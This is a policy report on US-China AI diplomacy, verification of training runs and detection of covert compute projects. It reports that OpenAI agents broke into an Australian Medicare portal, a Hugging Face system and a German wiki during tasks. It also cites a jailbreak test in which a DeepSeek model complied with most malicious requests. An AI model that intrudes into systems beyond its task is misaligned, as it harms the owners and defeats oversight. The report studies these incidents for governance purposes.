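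By the same account, safety practice in Chinese companies is weak. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none of those results covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In an American government test using a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from tighter restrictions on them, but the government ran the test.

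None of this shows whether China would accept limits. In the original game, both governments race when they have no agreement, even if they would much prefer one, so a country's racing is weak evidence of whether it would stop if its rival did. The same applies to the United States. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

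### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not hold a second round. They discussed AI again on 20 September 2026, alongside trade talks in New York (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

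Some people have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither government has explained when it would use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff it or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

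The Cold War offers a more precise precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. A similar agreement for AI might require each government to warn the other whenever a model escapes its developer's control and enters computers in the other country.

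A duty to tell other governments about AI incidents would work only if governments heard about the incidents themselves. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia's government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such a duty therefore depends partly on domestic laws that make companies report promptly.

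The two sides had overlapping plans for the November round. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed shared definitions of serious risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a role for more countries. The list also included consequences for a side that failed to report, which would have gone well beyond anything in the September announcements.

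### What happened in November

There is no public evidence that the November round took place as a separate meeting or produced a text. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen began, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published after the summit, still described the round as set for November. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the dialogue, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting there would advance it.

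Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the commitment both as a human taking part in "any military decisions" made by AI and as AI not acting autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would allow an autonomous system to fire at a single drone or vehicle, which the first seems to rule out.

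China's official account doesn't mention the pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI. Yang and Wang (2026) report for the state news agency, in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations in general. Udinmwen (2026) noted nine days later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

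The pledge may still have some value. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new statement appears to extend that principle to other weapons. But an outsider can rarely tell whether a person or a program approved a strike, so d for this pledge is close to zero. The pledge will probably hold only where commanders want to keep control anyway.

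On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in 2023, but it did not oblige them to change anything.

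| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds in law |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Announced in September, no separate November session on record | Nobody |
| Incident channel | Announced in September, no published criteria for using it | Nobody |
| Humans in military decisions | Described by Bessent, no published text | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | Nobody |
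| China's domestic AI rules | In force | Companies that operate in China |

The international measures are all voluntary, and none limits how powerful a system either country may build. But if both governments use the incident channel, each will learn something about how honestly the other reports bad news, which would improve its estimate of q.

### Securing a lead first

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should secure a large lead before expecting much from talks. It thinks they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. If time horizons keep growing at the pace METR currently measures, those of the best American models would then be ten to a hundred times as long as those of the best Chinese models.

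Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. When rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to pass rules that might slow their own developers. A country two years ahead could spend several months on testing and remain in front. It would also have more to offer Beijing and more to threaten it with. If the talks failed, the more powerful systems would belong to democracies and not to a government that already uses AI for censorship and mass surveillance. That last point is a reason to want the lead even for someone who doubts that it would produce an agreement.

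The best Chinese open models now trail by three to seven months, and the plan needs a far larger lead than that. Anthropic blames the narrow gap on leaks in the chip controls and the copying of American models.

A large lead could also remove the leader's reason to negotiate. Suppose the United States expected a payoff of 4.5 from an open race and China expected 0.5. China would accept mutual restraint with a payoff of 4 each, but the United States would refuse. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing to grow into a durable lead in AI, and Daley thinks a leader in that position would reject monitoring. China can foresee this, so it would find an American promise to negotiate after winning hard to believe, and it would have good reason to steal models or hide projects in the meantime.

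The two sides could still agree on unequal limits that preserved part of the American lead, worth perhaps 5 to the United States and 3 to China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal in this way. But China would have more reason to cheat if it got only 3 from complying, and d would have to exceed one half to deter it, twice the threshold for the equal agreement.

Nuclear history gives little support to the strategy of negotiating limits from a lead. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while the United States had a monopoly on the bomb. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. Two cases can't prove that parity helps, especially since satellites had made verification much easier by then.

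### Negotiating now

The alternative is to negotiate limits now, as Scher and colleagues propose. Neither government can yet be sure who will win, so both have something to gain from an agreement that would protect the loser. Talks would also make it easier to start the joint testing of verification methods that Daley recommends.

Dodge and Hochberg fear that only one side would comply with a cap, which is a serious objection to signing one before anyone can verify compliance. China might also demand an end to chip controls in return for a promise it could break. But American chips may be a weaker bargaining tool than either side of this debate assumes, because China has taken so few of the H200s that Washington approved.

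These objections apply much more to a cap than to an exchange of warnings. If China promised to report incidents and broke the promise, the United States would be little worse off than with no promise, but if the United States stopped large training runs while China secretly continued, the loss could be enormous. It therefore makes sense to negotiate incident reports and advance notice of large runs now, and to agree to a cap only once there is evidence that d is high enough. Whether it is depends on how quickly outsiders could find a hidden project.

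A government can also pursue both strategies for some time. Protecting model weights from theft preserves a lead and would also make a later treaty harder to evade. A government in the lead has to choose between the strategies when a treaty would require it to stop a training run that it expects to win the race.

### Rules worth having even if no rival follows

In the game, a country that holds back scores 0 if its rival races. That fits a long pause or a tight cap on training, but many domestic rules benefit the country that adopts them whatever its rivals do. China never asked the United States to match its rules on generative AI. The Party wanted control over the model output Chinese citizens saw, and it accepted some delay to get it.

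Security against theft is the clearest American example. A Chinese company that stole the best American model would wipe out a lead of about three months, or 13 weeks. A rule on protecting model weights that delayed developers by a week would therefore preserve more of the lead than it used up if it cut the chance of such a theft by more than one in 13, or about 8 percentage points. Companies have their own reasons to guard their weights, but a theft would also harm the rest of the country, so they may spend too little on security.

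A rule can also use a short lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a law could require a similar head start for defenders whenever a new model was unusually good at breaking into computers. Americans would benefit from the repairs even if a Chinese company released an equally capable model a few months later. They might even benefit more in that case, because attackers would find fewer flaws left.

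Other rules lose part of their value when a rival doesn't adopt them. If American developers have to stop their models from helping anyone make a pathogen, a would-be attacker can still get that help once someone abroad publishes the weights of a comparable model. Until then, the rule gives some months to improve vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. It also keeps the most widely used and easiest-to-use products from giving that help.

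A legislator can compare each proposal's benefit at home with how much of its lead the country would lose if no other country followed. Incident reporting, protection of model weights and early access for defenders do well on this test because they reduce the lead by days or weeks. A ban on training more capable models does badly because the country loses more ground every month that the rival continues, and a government is unlikely to keep such a ban for long without an agreement.

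## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Whether a cap on training is worth signing depends largely on d, the chance of catching a cheat in time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. But agencies can't tell from a site's location what its chips are doing, since the same chips can serve a chatbot one week and train a new model the next.

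*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the site really do the work it declared? Did that work obey the rules? Did the site's chips do anything else? Does the country have other large sites that it never declared? The first three concern declared facilities, and the fourth is a separate problem. A government that wants to cheat will do so in whichever way inspectors are least likely to detect, so the overall detection rate, d, is roughly the lowest of the four rates. If inspectors caught 95 per cent of false declarations but only 40 per cent of undeclared work at known sites, their lowest rate, d would be about 40 per cent.

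The framework covers only jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller jobs could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error, and checking them would mean intruding on far more computers.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. One relies on security features inside the AI chips. "Secure boot" lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could make the chip keep a signed record of every job. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run a program they have both inspected on encrypted data and see only the result. These features would give the fullest view of a chip's work, but one government may not trust the other's chipmaker, and engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities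 in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Two other layers use separate devices, which can be much simpler than an AI chip. Network taps copy some of the data passing between chips or servers, so analysts can compare it with the declared work. Sensors measure physical signs such as power draw. Engineers could add both to existing data centres, although tapping every link between chips would require redesigned hardware.

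Sensors are less precise, because inspectors have to infer the computation from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site that diverts some of its capacity from serving customers to undeclared training. Training repeats the same step, so its power draw rises and falls regularly, about once a second in the study's illustration. Serving customers doesn't produce this pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current in individual chips, using recordings from Nvidia's H200 that include training hidden within declared serving. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power draw alone could reveal what a chip is doing if a government were trying to disguise it.

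The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They work because large projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. These layers also help protect the technical ones, since someone who helped to tamper with a chip or sensor could report it. Their reliability is hard to estimate because a government can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. AI is also taking over some of the engineers' work, which will leave fewer potential witnesses, though people still build and maintain the data centres.

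Several mediocre layers could add up to a good system. If three layers each independently caught half of all violations, together they would catch 87.5 per cent. But the layers that rely on people may well not be independent, because a government that can coach its engineers for interviews can probably also frighten off whistleblowers.

### One training run from declaration to final count

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires sites to declare smaller ones. A data centre with 100,000 H100s declares that over the next 90 days it will train a 400-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens and otherwise serve customers. By the standard formula, the training will take 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about four weeks of the site's time. Each stage of checking gives the other government some information:

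| Stage | What the other government learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The number of chips, and the size and dates of the run | Code, training data and weights |
| Sealed records | A fingerprint of each record and when it arrived | The contents of the records |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the sample matches the records | The sample itself |
| Testing the model | The result of each agreed test | The weights and any untested abilities |
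| Counting the computation | How hard the whole site worked | Who the customers were and what they asked |

During training, the site saves its code, its data and regular snapshots of the weights. A standard program turns each file into a hash, a short string of characters, and the site sends the other government only the hashes. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, but any later change to the file would produce a different hash, so the site can't rewrite its records unnoticed.

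The owner could still leave something out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps that automatically hash everything entering or leaving the site. A glass splitter gives both sides the same signal, so the owner can check that the taps send out only hashes. The design mainly concerns models that serve customers. It would not directly prevent secret training inside the site, but would make it hard to send the results out unnoticed.

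Inspectors then pick records at random. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check k of them, they will pick at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 per cent are false, it takes about 3,200 checks to reach 96 per cent. These numbers stay the same however many records there are.

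For each record the inspectors pick, the site supplies the snapshot of the weights, the code and the next batch of data. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training up to the following snapshot. The result should match the site's own snapshot closely but perhaps not exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors have to allow for these differences, and they need further tests to catch records faked to pass this check.

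If the site saves 10,000 snapshots at even intervals, the weights alone fill 8 petabytes. Re-running 300 of those intervals repeats 3 per cent of the training, so to keep up with the run, the trusted computer needs 3 per cent as many chips as the site, or 3,000 H100s. At $45,000 each, including a share of the building and power supply, they would cost $135 million, compared with $4.5 billion for the site. With only 1,000 chips, the check would take about 12 weeks and end eight weeks after the model was finished.

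Building a computer that two rival governments both trust is hard. Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that they would build and guard together. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes avoiding shared chips by giving each government its own computer in an isolated room at the site. A result could leave only if both computers agreed. The paper notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

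Once inspectors know the records are genuine, they can check them against the rules. The declared run is 4 per cent below the treaty's limit. The trusted computer could also test the finished model for dangerous abilities, though MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing such tests.

Finally, inspectors compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula:

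computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the training took 9.6 × 10²⁵ and serving customers took 2 × 10²⁶, about 1.5 × 10²⁵ would be unexplained.

That is only 5 per cent of the total, but it is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a year later it would almost be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The estimate of utilisation matters just as much. If the chips actually ran at 45 per cent, inspectors would have missed another 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that checks from outside the chip suit agreements under which a small fraction of undeclared computing does little harm, and fewer agreements will meet that condition as algorithms improve.

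A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Cankaya's examples include a cosmic ray that flips a bit and inspection software that misjudges an unusual case. If inspectors made a million checks a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, they would get about one false alarm a day. Treating every alarm as a violation would wreck the treaty, but if governments routinely dismissed alarms, a cheat could blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending only when they establish error or malice.

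### What works now and what doesn't

Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart stress that such physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The START I nuclear treaty set a precedent, with inspectors making hundreds of site visits in its first few years. Governments could also set up whistleblower programmes and interviews quickly. Scher and Thiergart expect these to be effective, whereas the Oxford report considers them too unreliable for an agreement to depend on alone. Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use but are uncertain how effective they would be.

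Scher and Thiergart's most practical technical idea is to limit the connections between chips. A site could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to customers but not the much larger volume of data that groups would have to exchange to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the cables without needing access to the code, and existing equipment would need only small changes.

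Nobody can yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what a data centre computes. The Oxford report allows five years of serious effort to change that. It assumes that a cheat could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which makes verification harder, but also that governments want the system enough to build it.

The forecasts for individual devices vary more. The Oxford report estimates that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's hardware. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one device that could be added to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for ideal solutions and only months for less secure ones. Baker and colleagues give no date in their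 main findings and warn that states could probably get round the technical layers until research progresses substantially. The forecasts differ partly over what counts as finished, because a device that works in a cooperative data centre may be years away from withstanding a hostile government.

The reports agree that re-running samples depends on a trusted computer that nobody has built, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that the security features in today's chips could resist a well-funded state. The Oxford report is more hopeful about these features because leading chips already have them, so work could start quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that chip-based metering and cryptographic proof of lawful training still don't exist in a form governments can rely on.

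Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually replace the trusted computer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, argues that a developer could use them to prove facts about a training run. It notes that laws based on training compute currently rely on developers' own reports. Cankaya would adopt such proofs once they mature, but bases the main design on re-running samples.

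Several groups tested parts of these systems in 2026. The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its findings more useful than a company's own demonstration. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated code that all parties can inspect and that reveals only what they have agreed to share. These trials are small. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, compared with 100,000 at the site in the example.

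Nobody has a reliable price for a full system. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration of their tapping device would cost about a few months' pay for a small engineering team, plus a modest amount for parts. Equipping the world's data centres is a much bigger job, because precise accounting might need millions of devices, with a sensor or tap for every AI chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. The target in Cankaya's working paper is to keep the whole system below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. In the example, the trusted computer alone costs 3 per cent, although several sites could share one if they trained at different times.

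### Better monitoring can also mean better spying

Daley expects fear of spying and demands for stronger proof to reinforce each other, and the example shows how this could start. The final count shows how heavily the site was used. Someone who combined a few years of such counts with satellite pictures, job advertisements and chip purchases might work out how quickly a country can switch its computers to military work. Its government would therefore have a reason to restrict what inspectors see.

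Technical evidence can't settle how much proof is enough. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes a dispute over how easily a country could muffle an underground nuclear test. Muffling was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. The unexplained 5 per cent in the example would invite the same argument, because senators who disliked the treaty could call it a secret training run and those who liked it could call it measurement error.

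The danger is real, but the cycle isn't inevitable. The Oxford report points out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and helped bring about the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Missiles were easier to separate from civilian industry than AI chips are. Still, a check that releases only "match" or "no match" gives a spy much less information than a human inspection of a laboratory. Daley's objection applies more strongly to the declaration and the final count, which have to reveal something about the whole site.

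Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Engineers would design each monitoring channel to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected government could check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. The glass splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design does part of this. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but Daley doesn't think this shows that filterability would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. No filter can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

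Another remedy is to have independent teams test any loophole said to make a treaty unverifiable. They would work under assumptions agreed in advance, disclose who funded them and report how uncertain their results are. A panel with security clearance could handle sensitive cases, publishing its conclusions but not its methods. These tests would make it harder to reopen the same technical dispute whenever an agreement was close, but the approach would fail if either government distrusted the panel.

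There is some interest in both China and the United States in the joint testing that Daley recommends, though this interest does not commit either government to admit inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong recommends tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs much like those in the Western proposals. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP itself wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

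Daley expects these remedies to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it. They would also be of little use if the checks came too late, because a government that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model can punish the violation but can't undo it. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that governments agree in advance, which would start with closer inspection and could extend to suspending access to each other's markets.

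## Finding secret projects and acting in time

Penalties that governments agree on in advance matter only if somebody discovers the violation. Hidden work ranges from an unreleased model at a well-known company to a state programme that only a few officials know about. The company's model should be much easier to find because a regulator knows whom to ask, but in 2026 governments still learned late of several incidents at companies.

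### Undisclosed work inside known companies

Developers normally use a new model internally before they release it, and some models are never released. Many legal duties begin only at release, so outsiders know least about a model before then. Staff may also run it without the safeguards that customers get.

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicines (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. By late September, investigators had no evidence that it had reached personal information.

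Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, 92 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to discover the breach and then at least 29 more to tell Australia.

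A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, would have brought the news to Australia about 26 days sooner. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the company hadn't yet noticed the incident. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor internal agents while they work.

Other cases suggest the same. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), described a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI models, including an internal prototype, got into Hugging Face, an online library used by AI researchers. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the intrusion lasted days and OpenAI noticed it only well after the FBI had been told. OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki site, and Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters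 published the story. Some employees had known about it for weeks. A regulator may therefore learn more from staff who are legally protected when they talk to it than from a reporting form.

California's SB 53 comes closest to a duty to report internal use, because it requires summaries of internal risk, normally every three months. But it defines a serious incident mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report of the breach even to California. The law doesn't require any report to the country whose computers a model enters.

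Australia plans to go further. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. According to Information Age, the government has accepted all 18 recommendations. It wants a regulator that can penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Unlike a reporting deadline alone, that offence would give companies a reason to watch their agents.

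Incident reports can still miss the most important internal work. Unlike a break-in, which the victim may notice, a company's use of a model to help design its successor goes unnoticed outside the company. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore recommends that frontier companies publish information about how far they have automated their own research. Rivals could learn what works from full publication, so a company could instead give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary.

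A regulator could also place its own inspectors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and MIRI's researchers suggest something similar for AI companies under a treaty. Resident inspectors can learn about a project before anyone writes a report on it. But they might leak trade secrets or come to see things as the company does, and they would need skills that AI companies pay far more for than governments do.

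### What a state would have to hide

A state that hides an AI project won't answer a regulator's questions, so other governments have to find the project from outside. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has tried to estimate how well they could do this. In its main example, China hides computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, 500,000 H100s would draw 700 megawatts. That is about a third of the power planned for the Luma site in Saudi Arabia, and more than half of the 1.2 gigawatts planned for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Newer chips do more computation per watt and might bring the total down to around 450 megawatts, still enough to power a few hundred thousand American homes. At $45,000 per H100-equivalent, including a share of the building and power supply, the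 project would cost $22.5 billion.

The chips would also be a large share of what China can make. A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much standard training arithmetic as an H100, so IFP's forecast for Huawei's 2026 production comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take more than a year of that output, or a great many foreign chips. Feith testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. A project using Huawei chips would therefore need several times as many as one using Nvidia's newest, and probably more electricity and floor space.

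### Where the evidence would come from

Baker and colleagues describe six layers, but only those that don't depend on access to a site help much in finding an undeclared one. The most direct evidence is a count of chips. Few factories can make them, so inspectors could compare the number that left each factory with the number in known data centres. Any gap could come from hidden chips, broken chips or mistakes in the records.

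In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so a hidden project with 500,000 would have a quarter of 1 per cent of the total. A 1 per cent error in the records would be four times the size of that project. Inspectors stationed in the factories could count new chips accurately, but for chips sold before an agreement they would have to rely on old invoices and customers' memories.

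Chip smuggling shows how incomplete such evidence can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds that indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total is 660,000, so these public sources cover less than half. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, or perhaps 450 chips, and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the total. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than either group.

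Satellite images can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect heat, which is what nearly all of a data centre's electricity becomes. These signs show that a large data centre exists but seldom reveal who uses it or for what. Fortune (2026) describes a report, citing a US official, that DeepSeek had a data centre full of banned Nvidia Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. American officials apparently knew the location and the type of chip but were unsure how the company had obtained the chips.

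Analysts can also look for secret projects by tracking purchases. A large site needs transformers, cooling and network equipment, and high-bandwidth memory, and only a handful of companies make some of these. One unusual order is weak evidence, but analysts can use several related orders to decide where to point a satellite.

Changes in what researchers publish and where they work can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A secret AI project would also need researchers, and MIRI's researchers think only a few hundred people may be critical to progress at the frontier. If many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs at once, intelligence agencies would want to know why. This signal will weaken as AI does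 more of the research.

Informants have often revealed what technology missed, as defectors did with Biopreparat. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from most Americans, but Soviet spies were reporting from inside Los Alamos. Informants can also explain a project's purpose, which a photograph of a roof doesn't show.

Three secret nuclear sites give a rough idea of how long it takes to expose or stop a secret project. An opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz about two years after construction began. The plant at Fordow became public after about three years, although Western agencies had known of it for some time. Syria had been building a reactor at Al Kibar for about six years when Israel bombed it in 2007. The average is between three and four years, but the sample leaves out any site that nobody has found.

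### Plan A's estimate

The most detailed estimate for AI comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, called Plan A, and not as a forecast. In it, the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can monitor. They then let AI improve under a shared ceiling and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

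Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, treats that decade as the deadline for the two countries to get what they want from the deal.

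A world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029 is plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about a third of China's total, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that was a tenth of the world's capacity, the world had about 20 million, and the stock would reach 200 million by the start of 2029 if it grew by a factor of 2.2 a year. IFP forecast that American companies alone would likely add about 17 million in 2026, so growth on that scale had already begun.

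The size of the hidden share is less certain. The missing 1.5 per cent of 200 million chips would be 3 million, six times the 500,000 in the scenario's main example. That share is just above the team's 80 per cent interval for what China could divert, 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing. The team's median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would find them later. The smaller project's slower progress therefore can't be assumed for a project with the larger share.

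All these numbers depend on the United States carrying out the plan competently and on China starting to divert chips only a year before the deal. The record on smuggling is less encouraging. On the figures above, 660,000 smuggled chips were about 3 per cent of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A leaves unlocated. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 chips, was about 1.5 per cent. But the smugglers faced only ordinary export enforcement, without inspectors in Chinese data centres or a treaty giving anyone the right to inspect them. Smuggled chips in commercial data centres may also be fairly easy to find once inspectors can visit.

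One of MIRI's researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape under MIRI's proposed treaty, but says that nobody really knows. Plan A reports that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. They are very confident that no covert project exists by 2040 in their scenario, because they expect lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing secrets. Without such technology they are less sure, but still think it very likely that someone would detect a project of 500,000 chips. They consider covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has greatly accelerated AI research, because a hidden project would then have less left to do.

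### Cheaper training and leaked research

The strongest criticism of the ten-year figure is that a hidden project can't easily obtain more chips, but it can develop better algorithms to make more use of the ones it has. Plan A may even help it do so, because it requires companies to publish their AI research so that none can hide a dangerous breakthrough. Plan A acknowledges that published ideas will reach covert projects, and proposes that regulators steer companies towards advances that require too much computation for a hidden project to copy.

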